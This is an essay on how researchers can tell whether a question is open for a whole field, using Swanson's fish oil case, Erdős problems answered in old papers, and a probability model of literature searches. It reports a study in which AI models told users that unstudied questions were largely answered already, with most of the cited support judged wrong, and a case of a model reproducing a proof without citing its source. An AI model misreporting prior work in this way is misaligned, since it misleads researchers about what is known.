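In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson described a case in which nobody had put together findings that were already published. Raynaud's syndrome makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Medical researchers had reported that patients tended to have unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and vessels that constricted too readily. Diet researchers had reported that fish oil thinned the blood and made platelets less likely to clump and vessels less likely to constrict. Fish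 oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's, but the two groups almost never cited each other, and Swanson found no article that suggested the treatment. The last three words of his paper's title, *Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson, 1986), name the general phenomenon. *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) defines it as the implicit links between literatures that are logically related but not connected by citations.

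The two literatures gave researchers reason to test fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, but didn't show that it would work, because it might have changed patients' blood too little to matter. In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a small controlled trial in which fish oil helped people with primary Raynaud's tolerate cold, but not people whose Raynaud's came with another disease.

Swanson's question is hard to classify as open or closed. All the findings he used were in print and easy to look up, but nobody had drawn the conclusion, so it failed even the first of the five conditions. Someone searching for fish oil and Raynaud's together would have found nothing and rightly thought the question was open. But she could have made progress without new experiments, because the first step required only reading two sets of papers.

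### New to one person, new in history

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a distinction in *The Creative Mind* (1990) that resembles the one between personal gaps and field gaps. She called an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before. An idea is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is therefore also P-creative.

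A researcher who works out an answer for herself fills a gap in her own knowledge. Her idea is P-creative, meaning that it is new to her. If nobody has ever had the idea before, she also fills a gap in the field's knowledge. MacIver and his friend had a P-creative idea that somebody else had already published.

The match isn't perfect. Boden's history includes everyone who has ever lived, whereas a field consists of its present members and the records they can use. If a scientist today worked out Dr Q's hidden result, the idea would be new to the field, though not new in history. People also fill most of their personal gaps by reading or asking, which takes no creativity in Boden's sense.

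Boden thought that psychologists who want to explain creativity should concentrate on ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creativity), because whether somebody else had the idea first doesn't affect how that person's mind produced it. Rediscovering a theorem can take as much ingenuity as discovering it, so a researcher can't tell from how hard she worked, or how clever her solution was, whether anyone had found it before.

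### Feeling that one understands what others understand

People can mistake their own ignorance for their field's, but they can also make roughly the opposite mistake and treat other people's understanding as their own. Sloman and Rabb tested this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*. They gave online volunteers brief descriptions of invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, but no explanations. They said that scientists either did or did not understand the phenomenon, and asked the volunteers to rate their own understanding from 1 to 7.

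Brown University's press release *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports that in the study's first experiment, with 69 people, the average rating of their own understanding was 2.42 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when scientists didn't. Participants learned nothing about how the rock glowed in either case.

The second experiment, with 106 people, added a version in which scientists understood the phenomenon but could not share the explanation because it was a government secret. Ratings averaged 1.93 when the scientists' knowledge was open, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when they had none. Sloman and Rabb conclude that the effect does not occur when the explanation is secret. The average for secret knowledge falls between the other two, so a small effect is still possible, but people apparently care whether they could get the explanation.

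In their third experiment, Sloman and Rabb tested whether the volunteers were just embarrassed to admit that they didn't understand something, or were rating how easy the phenomenon was to understand. They told some of 244 people that such phenomena were easy to understand and others that they were hard. If either were true, this should have changed the effect, but it made no difference. In the fourth, they reminded 257 people that a description is not an explanation, and the averages were still 2.10 and 1.90. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the predicted effect in China too.

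The differences are small, between a fifth and two-thirds of a point on the seven-point scale, and nearly all the averages are close to the bottom, so most people realised they didn't understand. The volunteers also had no stake in the glowing rock, so researchers may behave differently in their own field. Still, the error matters because people who believe a field gap is closed find it slightly harder to notice the personal gap that remains. If everyone in a field assumes that somebody else understands why a standard method works, it is possible that nobody does and nobody asks.

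### A result known inside one company

Suppose thirty employees of an AI company know that a certain training method fails, but the company does not let them publish the result. The result meets the first condition and, within the company, the last two. It is not in print, and outsiders would not find it by searching.

Few philosophers would deny that the company knows the result. It is harder to say whether alignment research as a field knows it. The company's employees belong to the field, so by definition there is no field gap. But by Pruss's test or Bird's, the field doesn't know the result, because most of its members can't access it.

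The definition correctly settles whether an outsider who repeated the work would be the first to find the result, but it is a poor guide to whether she should repeat it. She can't read the result anywhere and probably can't get it by asking, so doing the experiment may be her only way to learn it. If she published, everyone else would have access to the result too, and other researchers could check it for the first time. The thirty employees would learn little except that someone outside agrees with them.

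### A lemma that nobody has written down

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell report that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups relied partly on what the group theorist Michael Aschbacher called "well-known" theorems, which had never been written down. Specialists knew these theorems, so there was no gap in the field's knowledge. An outsider could not have found them by searching the literature, however thoroughly, but could have learned them in one conversation with the right specialist.

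Finding the right person could be difficult. The mathematicians who worked on the classification formed a fairly tight group that shared preprints, techniques and graduate students, and outsiders struggled to contribute. Rittberg, Tanswell and Van Bendegem (2018), in *Epistemic Injustice in Mathematics*, argue that some "folk theorems", as mathematicians call results of this kind, can be a source of injustice. Insiders may tell an outsider who proves one that it is already known, and she has no text to check whether they had the same theorem.

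Unwritten knowledge also lasts only as long as the people who have it, which worried Stephen Smith, one of the mathematicians who completed the classification: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." And it hasn't gone through the checks that Bird's account requires. Each specialist may believe the lemma because all the others seem to, and someone who tries to write out the proof may discover that it needs an extra assumption. So hearing that "everyone knows" a result gives an outsider good evidence that it isn't new, but somewhat weaker evidence that it is true.

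### A correct proof that few can follow

In 1970 Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein published a 260-page paper that became part of the classification of finite simple groups. Paul Fong, who reviewed it for other mathematicians, readily admitted that he had neither read nor followed all the details. Group theorists accepted such papers partly because they trusted the people who wrote them.

Computers can now supply some of that assurance. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked specialists in computer-checked mathematics to verify one of his proofs because, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough. Half a year later they had confirmed it. In 2026 Anthropic's AI agents produced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* puts at 13 million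 lines of code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* points out that proofs written for people skip many obvious steps, but the checking program needs every one. Including them all makes the result very secure and the text close to unreadable.

Such a proof easily meets the first four conditions. Whether it meets the last depends on what "build on" means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in a comment quoted by TechRadar that proofs of this kind are now robust enough to be built upon. That is true when a later proof uses the theorem as a premise, because the theorem then only needs to be correct. But someone who wants to adapt the method to a different problem needs to know why it works, and may get little help from 13 million lines of code. For Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians can turn to the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995.

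Specialists may not yet understand newer results. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that OpenAI has released 719 manuscripts in which it claims to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Specialists will need time to work through that many, and a computer check can establish that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. At that point the theorem is known to be true, but a mathematician who wonders why it is true may have found a gap in knowledge that everyone else in the field shares.

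## The Erdős problems: open questions that had already been answered

A theorem can be in print for decades, in a form that is easy enough to understand, while the people who want it believe it is unproved. Some of the best-documented cases come from a list of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed many hundreds of problems. Some became central to branches of mathematics, while others appeared in passing in a long paper and hardly anyone thought about them again.

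### What "open" meant on the list

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. Bloom began collecting them in 2023 and later put them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom half expected nobody else to use it. Each problem has its own page and a status, roughly either "open" or "solved".

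In a disclaimer on the site, Bloom explains that a problem's "open" status reflects Bloom's current belief, and that there may be papers Bloom doesn't know about. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025), "open" meant in practice that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one.

As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent some time on Erdős problem 490 and described it to other students as a beautiful problem. A 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had already solved it.

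### The announcement of October 2025

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was looking through the list of Erdős problems and noticed problem 339, which seemed too easy to have stayed unsolved for so long. Sawhney would once have tried Google, but this time gave the problem to ChatGPT, which returned a reference to a solution (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*).

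Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main language model at the time, every problem on the list marked "open" and told it to search for a solution despite the label. It found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. The references were generally accurate and fairly easy for the two mathematicians to check.

Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Many readers took this to mean ten new proofs. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Bloom, GPT-5 had only found solutions in existing papers he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called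 the episode embarrassing. The post was deleted, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

The word "found" was ambiguous, because people can find a solution in a library or by thinking, but "previously unsolved" was wrong. Bloom had claimed only that he knew of no solutions, which the website recorded as "open", and the announcement turned this into a claim that no mathematician had solved the problems. This is the step from "I do not know" to "nobody knows", except that the people who took it relied on Bloom's ignorance rather than their own.

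### Why the old answers were hard to find

Problem 339 comes from a paper by Erdős and Graham that runs to about 100 pages, poses many other problems, and has roughly 700 citations. Anyone looking for a solution by following citations would have had to work out which of those papers dealt with this problem.

Problem 515 is to determine whether certain integrals stay finite along some path to infinity. A 1984 paper had already proved a more general result about subharmonic functions. It mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem, so a search for either would have missed it.

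Problem 1043 concerns a region of the plane defined by any polynomial of a certain kind. Erdős and two colleagues asked in 1958 whether the region always casts a shadow of length 2 or less in some direction. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that it doesn't, with an example in which every shadow is longer than 2.386. He gave this answer in a brief aside between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The 1961 paper also solved several other problems from the same list. Its official reviewer overlooked the aside, as did many later readers.

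All three answers were in print, but a competent search in 2024 would probably have missed them. A year later they were much easier to find, because a mathematician could paste the statement of a problem into a model and have it look for papers with the same content in different words.

### From 700 problems to four new solutions

Google DeepMind ran a larger study soon afterwards. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave 700 "open" problems from Bloom's list to Aletheia, a mathematics system based on the Gemini model. Another AI step checked the answers and discarded most of them. That left 200 that human experts could grade, and they judged 63 technically correct.

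Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. He sometimes stated problems loosely, and a loose statement can have an easy answer that doesn't address the intended question.

The team then had to find out whether the 13 answers were new, which was the most laborious step. Nine seemed new at first, but as the team checked the literature, the number fell to five by the time the paper appeared on 29 January 2026.

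It fell again a week later, when Wouter van Doorn noticed that the solved part of problem 935 was almost identical to part of problem 367. Van Doorn, who worked for a customer service company and did mathematics in his spare time, had posted the same construction on the page for problem 367 in November 2025. That page was on the website that the problems came from, but a team of 24 had missed the earlier answer.

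The revised paper therefore describes four rediscoveries and five cases in which Aletheia pointed to an existing solution, leaving four that seem to be new. Its abstract still says five. Quanta Magazine gives the corrected totals of four new solutions and nine old ones. The nine old answers were in a variety of places:

| Problem | Where the earlier answer was | What Aletheia did |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | A 1977 paper that Erdős co-wrote | Cited it |
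| 397 | A Chinese olympiad selection test | Found its own proof |
| 591 | A 2010 paper, after a mention in 1999 | Cited it |
| 659 | A 2014 blog post, which had most of the argument | Found its own proof |
| 705 | A Rutgers thesis from about 2000 | Cited it |
| 935 | A comment on Bloom's website | Found its own proof |
| 992 | A 1994 journal article | Cited it |
| 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper | Found its own proof |
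| 1105 | A 2005 article and an unpublished manuscript | Cited them |

The question in Problem 397 is whether an equation between certain products has only finitely many solutions. It has infinitely many. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies the problem as one from the 2012 test China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone discussing the test on a forum had called the problem too easy.

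Some mathematicians were unimpressed by the study. Yaël Dillies, writing in the Zulip chat of a community that produces computer-checked proofs, summarized the paper as "Thomas Bloom doesn't know every single relevant article that has ever been published". That is fair, but the study also shows how much work it takes to find out what Bloom, or anyone else, has missed.

### Problem 333: a question its author had already answered

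A set A of whole numbers is sparse if its share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. In 1980 Erdős and Graham asked whether every sparse set A has a second set B such that every member of A is the sum of two members of B, and the number of members of B up to N grows more slowly than √N. The square root matters because k numbers have only about k²/2 sums of pairs, so producing every number up to N takes at least about √(2N) of them. Erdős and Graham were asking whether producing only a sparse set always takes fewer.

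It isn't, because of a theorem that Erdős and D. J. Newman published in 1977. Roughly, for almost every choice of n numbers between 1 and N, B must have at least as many members as the smaller of n/log N and √N/2. If n is N^0.6, the chosen numbers are a vanishing share of the numbers up to N, but for large N the smaller of the two bounds is √N/2, so B can be smaller than √N by at most a constant factor. Choosing such numbers in one block after another, each much further out than the last, gives a single infinite set A for which no suitable B exists.

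The theorem came three years before the question, which Feng and colleagues call somewhat puzzling. Erdős may have forgotten the theorem, or may not have noticed that it answered the question.

Forty-five years later, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and a friend, Liam Price, were trying out AI models on batches of Erdős problems. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 on Bloom's website. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed to the 1977 paper. Feng and colleagues say the correction came from their team, because Aletheia had already found the paper.

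Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully, adding, "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching." By 4 January the pair had a proof for problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one.

### Problem 1089: an answer in a remark

Problem 1089 asks how many points it takes to force a given number of different distances between them. In the plane, the corners of an equilateral triangle are all the same distance apart, but any four points have at least two different distances. In d dimensions, at most d + 1 points can all be the same distance apart, so d + 2 points force at least two distances. Erdős wrote g_d(n) for the smallest number of points that forces n different distances, and asked in 1975 whether g_d(n)/dⁿ⁻¹ approaches a limit as d grows.

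The limit exists and equals 1/(n−1)!. Let s = n − 1 and take every list of d + 1 digits that has s ones and otherwise zeros. Treated as points, these lists all lie in a d-dimensional space. The distance between two of them depends only on how many ones they have in common, so there are at most s different distances. There are as many lists as there are ways to choose s places out of d + 1. Bannai, Bannai and Stanton proved in 1983 that a set with at most s distances has no more points than there are ways to choose s things out of d + s. When d is large, both numbers are close to dˢ/s!, which gives the limit.

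Bannai and Bannai had already answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. In Swanson's fish oil example, somebody still had to draw the conclusion, whereas here it was already in print and only had to be connected to the question.

### "Subconscious plagiarism"

According to its logs, Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper while working on problem 1089, though it mentioned the 1983 sequel many times. Feng and colleagues think Aletheia very likely absorbed the argument in training and reproduced it without naming the source, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". The logs show which pages a model opened, but not what it retained from its training data.

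Van Doorn posted the construction for problem 367 after the cutoff for the model's training data, and Aletheia didn't open that page, so it must have reached the same construction independently.

Bubeck and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 misled two experienced researchers. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had been curious for years about a question in coding theory, the study of how to protect data against errors. The question was how many checks a certain kind of code needs, given a network of n points. GPT-5 gave them several faulty arguments and then a correct proof that the code needs at least n/2 checks, rounded down. Guruswami and Gopalan found a construction that needs exactly that many, which completed the answer. Soon afterwards they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's part of the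 proof was identical to his.

The question had come up in work from 2015, so it may have been open for some of those years. Guruswami and Gopalan were still curious about it after Alon answered it because they didn't know he had. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro what was known about the question, its response cited Alon's paper. One query proves little, but it suggests that asking a model to solve a problem doesn't replace asking whether someone already has.

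Whether a model reproduced a proof from its training data or derived it independently matters for assigning credit and for judging what AI systems can do, but not for finding out whether the field already had the answer.

### Obscure problems and difficult problems

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed "open" because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. A problem can go fifty years without a solution because hundreds of people have tried and failed, or because almost nobody has tried. Weil's post also described the ten problems as having been open for decades, but that is evidence of difficulty only if people were working on them.

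Bloom makes the same distinction in a later paper with Adamczewski, *FrontierMath Erdős*. They write that many of the problems AI systems have solved had been forgotten by mathematicians until the website made them popular, and that small changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. The exceptions include the unit distance problem. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had written many papers on the problem and generally believed that Erdős's conjecture was correct, until an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026.

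An obscure problem is also more likely to have a forgotten solution. If somebody had settled the unit distance problem in 1981, even in a remark, the many people looking for a solution would have told one another. Hardly anyone was looking for the answer to problem 1089. Howlett quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that most Erdős problems have no wider implications. Howlett also reports that a solution to an obscure one is rarely worth sending to a journal and that later papers rarely cite it.

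### What the numbers can show

Nine of Aletheia's 13 good answers, or 69%, turned out to be old. The 13 are not a random sample of the "open" problems, only the ones Aletheia could solve or look up, so this doesn't mean that 69% of the whole list already had solutions. A model is more likely to succeed if the answer is in its training data or easy to find by searching. It is also more likely to succeed if standard methods are enough, in which case someone has probably used them already. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that only 1 to 2% of the attempts in a database of AI attempts on the list from around the same time had succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

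It makes more sense to compare the nine with all 700 problems. At least 1.3% of them had an answer, or most of one, already written down. The true share is probably higher, because Aletheia is unlikely to have found every old answer, and the figure leaves out the ten that GPT-5 had found in October. Howlett wrote in February 2026 that AI tools had helped to move about 100 problems to "solved" since October, mostly by searching the literature. If more than 50 of these had old solutions, then at least one in fourteen of the problems listed as open in October had already been solved. This is a rough estimate, because Howlett gives no breakdown.

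Applying the 69% to human researchers would be an even bigger mistake. Feng and colleagues say that so much redundancy would be "very unusual" in human results. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, because someone who works on a problem for months usually reads around it and talks to colleagues. It also covers only finished results. Bubeck and colleagues say that mathematicians have put a non-trivial amount of futile effort into Erdős problems that turned out to be solved already, and most of that effort would never have led to a paper that anyone could count.

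On 31 October 2025 the list had 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* gives 1,221 problems for 17 October 2026, with 576 resolved and 645 open. The number of resolved problems rose by 156 in a year, but the number of open ones fell by only 40 because Bloom kept adding problems. These totals don't distinguish new proofs from solutions found in old papers.

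### How to establish that a problem is open

After GPT-5 found solutions in old papers, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began posting their failed searches on the website too. Bubeck and colleagues call a failed search a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably contains no solution. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such searches find a solution when one exists. Bloom now takes each problem's status from a wiki that other people can update, so the status no longer depends on what one person has read.

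First Proof, a test of AI systems that began in February 2026, instead used ten problems that eleven mathematicians had recently solved but not published. The mathematicians first tried the problems on language models to check that no answer was in the training data. A partial proof of one problem still turned up online soon afterward, in an archived copy of Martin Hairer's personal website. Hairer had contributed the problem and forgotten that the proof was there.

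*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, introduced a benchmark that requires unsolved problems. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open in August. Each model had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, on a budget of $300 per conjecture. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five. One was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps "my first serious problem".

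Adamczewski and Bloom say that no proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known as of August 2026, but they don't describe a literature search for each one. The best evidence that none had already been solved is that mathematicians have given most of them a great deal of attention for decades, so a published solution would have been hard to overlook. The models also made no headway on most of the list despite having an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, but this is weaker evidence. Those papers came only from an online archive, which would leave out many older journal articles, and a model could have found a solution and then failed to write it in Lean.

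Decades of attention can be evidence that a problem is open, but only if the problem is famous. A researcher who has just thought of a question has no such evidence, because perhaps nobody has considered the question as she describes it. Anyone who has already answered it may have described it differently.

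## How likely it is that your question is open for everyone

A researcher who has just thought of a question she can't answer has a personal gap. The chance that it is also a field gap depends largely on how much of the field she already knows. A small model with hypothetical numbers illustrates how that chance changes.

Suppose that people in a field might ask 1,000 questions, of which S = 900 are closed and U = 100 are open. A particular person knows the answers to a share k of the closed questions. She can't answer the other (1 − k)S closed questions, or any of the open ones. If her curiosity is equally likely to settle on any question she can't answer, the chance that the question is open is

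U / (U + (1 − k)S)

A newcomer who knows a tenth of the closed questions can't answer the other 810, or the 100 open ones. The chance that her question is open is therefore 100 in 910, or 11%. The table also gives this chance for people who know more. Its last two columns are about literature searches that would find an existing answer 80% of the time, and the last one also assumes that the person is planning a 60-day project.

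| Share of closed questions known (k) | Closed questions she can't answer | Chance her question is open | Chance after a failed search | Longest search worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 810 | 11% | 38% | 43 days |
| 0.5 | 450 | 18% | 53% | 39 days |
| 0.9 | 90 | 53% | 85% | 23 days |
| 0.99 | 9 | 92% | 98% | 4 days |

### What expertise changes

As she learns what the field knows, fewer closed questions puzzle her, but the open ones still can. When k is close to 1, almost all the gaps left in her knowledge are also gaps in the field's. Puzzlement is therefore a good sign that a question is open for everyone if she is a specialist, but a poor one if she is a beginner.

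Going from knowing the answers to a tenth of the closed questions to knowing half of them raises the chance that her question is open for everyone by only 7 percentage points, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by 39. The chance depends on the share she doesn't know, which falls from 10% to 1% in that last step. Someone who has read half of a field's literature therefore has little more reason than a beginner to trust her puzzlement as a sign of an open question, although she probably feels much better informed. She also can't observe k directly, because she would need a list of the answers she has never met.

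The mix of questions matters about as much as expertise. With 500 closed and 500 open questions, even a question from the newcomer would have a 53% chance of being open. A young field may be closer to that mix than to nine closed questions for every open one. There is also no natural way to count questions, since anybody can produce more open ones by changing a detail, such as the number of layers in the network. The 1,000 therefore have to be questions that somebody might seriously want to answer.

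Some evidence about well-trained people comes from MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians ask one another questions. Martin and Pease (2013), in *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, examined 100 of the site's group theory questions, which assumed roughly PhD-level knowledge. Other users gave reasonable answers to 78% of them and partial or helpful ones to another 12%. Respondents mostly gave information they already knew, and 56% of the responses cited existing literature.

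In the model, 78% of a person's puzzles would be closed if she knew about 61% of the closed questions. This is not a serious estimate of what group theorists know, because users choose questions that suit the site, and some answers may have been new deductions that a respondent made on the spot. But the study suggests that people with doctoral training are often puzzled by something a colleague can explain.

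### What a failed search adds

A search that finds nothing has much the same effect as extra knowledge. If its recall is r, it misses an existing answer with probability 1 − r, so the closed term shrinks by that factor:

U / (U + (1 − r)(1 − k)S)

If someone knows half of the closed questions, a failed search with a recall of 0.8 cuts the number of closed questions hers could be from 450 to 90. The chance that her question is open rises from 18% to 53%, the same as if she had known 90% of the closed questions and not searched.

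Few searchers know what share of the relevant papers they find, and that share varies widely. In *Idea2Prior*, Yang, Tao and Huang (2026) gave three AI search tools informal descriptions of research ideas, each matching a particular paper. The tools put that paper in their top five results 37% to 53% of the time. The rate was 70% to 90% for detailed descriptions, counting one hit that the researchers credited to ChatGPT without observing it, and 10% to 30% for vague ones. A detailed description might be a request for a way to infer a neighbourhood's fuzzy edges from locations that residents contribute. Its vague counterpart was only the suggestion that maps should perhaps allow for disagreement about where a neighbourhood ends.

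These percentages are rough, because there were only ten descriptions at each level and another paper might sometimes have answered the same question. They still suggest that recall depends on how well a person can phrase what she wants to know, which newcomers tend to do badly. If a newcomer's vague search has a recall of 0.2, finding nothing raises the chance that her question is open for everyone from 11% to only 13%. For a specialist who knows 90% of the closed questions and searches with a recall of 0.9, finding nothing raises it from 53% to 92%.

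A search can return a long list of related papers and still miss many others. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for academic papers, at least one of three agents found a relevant paper on all but 20 of 1,111 queries. But to learn whether your question is open, you need to find the specific paper that settles it, if one exists, and that is harder than finding something relevant.

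The formula also gives every closed question the same recall. But the answers a specialist has missed after years of reading are probably badly titled or in other fields' journals, so her searches will tend to miss them too. A literature search also can't find unpublished answers. Martyn (1964), in *Unintentional duplication of research*, asked 647 scientists about useful information they had found too late. About a third of the items that would have spared them wasted work had not yet been published when their projects began. Some of these were awaiting publication, so the right colleague might have been able to tell the scientists about them.

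Two people can estimate their recall by searching separately and comparing results, a method that *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) develops for literature reviews. Suppose one finds 20 relevant papers and the other finds 15, with 12 in common. The first person found 12 of the second's 15, which suggests a recall of 80%. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25 papers. They have found 23 between them, so they have probably missed about two. This assumes that the two searches miss papers independently. Colleagues who share a vocabulary will miss many of the same papers, which makes the recall estimate too high.

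### Searches that wrongly report an answer

The model so far assumes that a search never mistakes an open question for a closed one. AI models sometimes make that mistake, or at least write as if the question were closed. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave six AI models 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers, which the models had not seen in training and could not find by searching. When they had to answer yes or no, the models correctly judged 78% to 100% of the questions to be unstudied, depending on the model, but they said so plainly in only 8% to 70% of their ordinary answers. GPT-6 Astra had the largest gap, at 98% against 8%.

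The ordinary answers mostly admitted that the question was open but said related papers had already answered most of it. Of 43 claims that a cited paper answered or nearly answered the question, an AI grader judged 34 wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims themselves. Zyskind used other AI models in place of human readers, and they almost never recommended dropping a project. Nobody yet knows whether such answers discourage human researchers.

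False reports matter more to a specialist. Suppose a search wrongly reports 5% of open questions as closed, which is within the range of mistakes in the yes-or-no answers. For someone who knows half of the closed questions, the model predicts 360 correct reports for every 5 false ones. For someone who knows 99% of them, it predicts about 7 for every 5. A specialist should therefore expect to be told fairly often that her question has been answered when it hasn't, and should read the cited paper before believing the report.

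### When searching pays

A search saves a project's worth of time if the question is closed and the search finds the answer. On average it pays when

chance closed × recall × days saved > days spent searching

If finding the answer would make a 60-day project pointless, a search saves someone who knows half of the closed questions an average of 0.82 × 0.8 × 60, or about 39 days, before subtracting the time spent searching. For someone who knows 99% of them, it saves about 4 days. A search is worthwhile on average if it takes less time than this, and a sensible search takes far less. In Yang and colleagues' test, the tools took between five and nine minutes per idea.

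Even the newcomer with the vague question, whose recall was only 0.2, could justify searching for nearly 11 days, although a failed search would tell her very little. After a search fails, the question is less likely to be closed, so further searching is worth less. In the 39-day case, a second search that would find half of the answers the first missed would be worth at most 14 days.

The rule has the same form as Jacob Steinhardt's rule for ordering the steps of a project in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. Steinhardt suggests calculating how much time each step would save, on average, by failing early. In one example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 10% chance of failing, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 60% chance. Doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average (10% of 240), and doing the hard one first saves 18 (60% of 30), so the easy task should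 come first.

A literature search is often a step of this kind, because a researcher who wants to publish will eventually have to describe earlier work. Searching first then adds work only if the project would have failed for another reason before she needed the search. If half of such projects fail, the specialist's limit doubles from 4 days to 8.

Rediscovery can also have some value as practice or as a check on the earlier result. If it is worth a fraction v of the project, finding the earlier result saves only a fraction (1 − v) of the days. If v is one half, the limits fall from 39 days to 20 and from 4 days to 2.

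For beginners, v may be close to 1. *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* recommends starting by replicating existing papers, since the aim of early work is to learn. Neel Nanda's 2025 guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, suggests practice projects of one to five days and tells readers not to worry about novelty in them. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. Even if 90% of a five-day project's value survives rediscovery, the newcomer with the vague question can justify about 40 minutes of searching. If she finds the answer, she can still do the project and compare her result with the published one.

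### Curiosity doesn't choose evenly

The least realistic assumption is that a person is equally likely to wonder about any question she can't answer. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, johnswentworth (2022) observes that newcomers to alignment tend to start with the same few ideas. johnswentworth guesses that about 75% of those who come from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. Those with a background in theory tend, as johnswentworth did, to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's goals from their behaviour, or a cooperative version of it.

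If newcomers are three times as likely to think of a given closed question as a given open one, the chance that your question is open at k = 0.5 falls from 18% to 7%. If they are a third as likely, perhaps because they come from an unusual background, it rises to 40%. Whatever k is, an idea that occurs to most people with a similar education has almost certainly occurred to somebody before.

But a common idea may contain many open questions. In a reply to the post, the researcher evhub objected that these were reasonable directions, but that each was a whole research topic rather than a solution. Many people have worked on the question "Can AI help with alignment?", and nobody has settled it. A newcomer who narrows it to one experiment is much more likely to have an open question, though that question is also more likely to matter to nobody.

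### Specialists outside their speciality

Using a single k for each person is another simplification, because specialists know one area well and also ask questions in areas they know less well. Imagine a researcher who knows 95% of the closed questions in her own area and 10% in a neighbouring one, where each area has 900 closed and 100 open questions. A question she can't answer has a 69% chance of being open if it is in her own area, but an 11% chance if it is in the neighbouring one, the same as for any newcomer.

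If she is equally curious about both areas, 86% of the questions that puzzle her will come from the neighbouring one, because she can answer so few of its questions. Only 19% of all the questions that puzzle her will be open for everyone. Experience in her own area may have taught her to trust her sense that something is unknown, and she is likely to trust it in the neighbouring area too, where that trust is misplaced.

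### Easy questions and useless ones

Easy questions are more likely to be closed, since others have had the same chance to answer them. A quick success is therefore a slight reason to suspect that the question was already closed. Suppose 60 days of work would settle 60% of the closed questions but only 10% of the open ones. Among the questions that someone with k = 0.5 can't answer but could settle in that time, fewer than 4% are open. Even at k = 0.99 the figure is 65%, compared with 92% of all the questions that person can't answer. For much the same reason, when Google DeepMind's system correctly answered the intended version of a supposedly open Erdős problem, the answer was usually already known.

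The model also doesn't account for whether an open question is worth answering. If a quarter of the open questions matter, someone who knows 90% of the closed questions has a 13% chance that her puzzle is both open and important. Reading more makes her puzzle more likely to be open, but it doesn't necessarily make an open puzzle more likely to matter. Some questions stay open only because nobody has wanted the answer, which a specialist should consider when she can't find earlier work on an easy question.

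### Borrowing somebody else's knowledge

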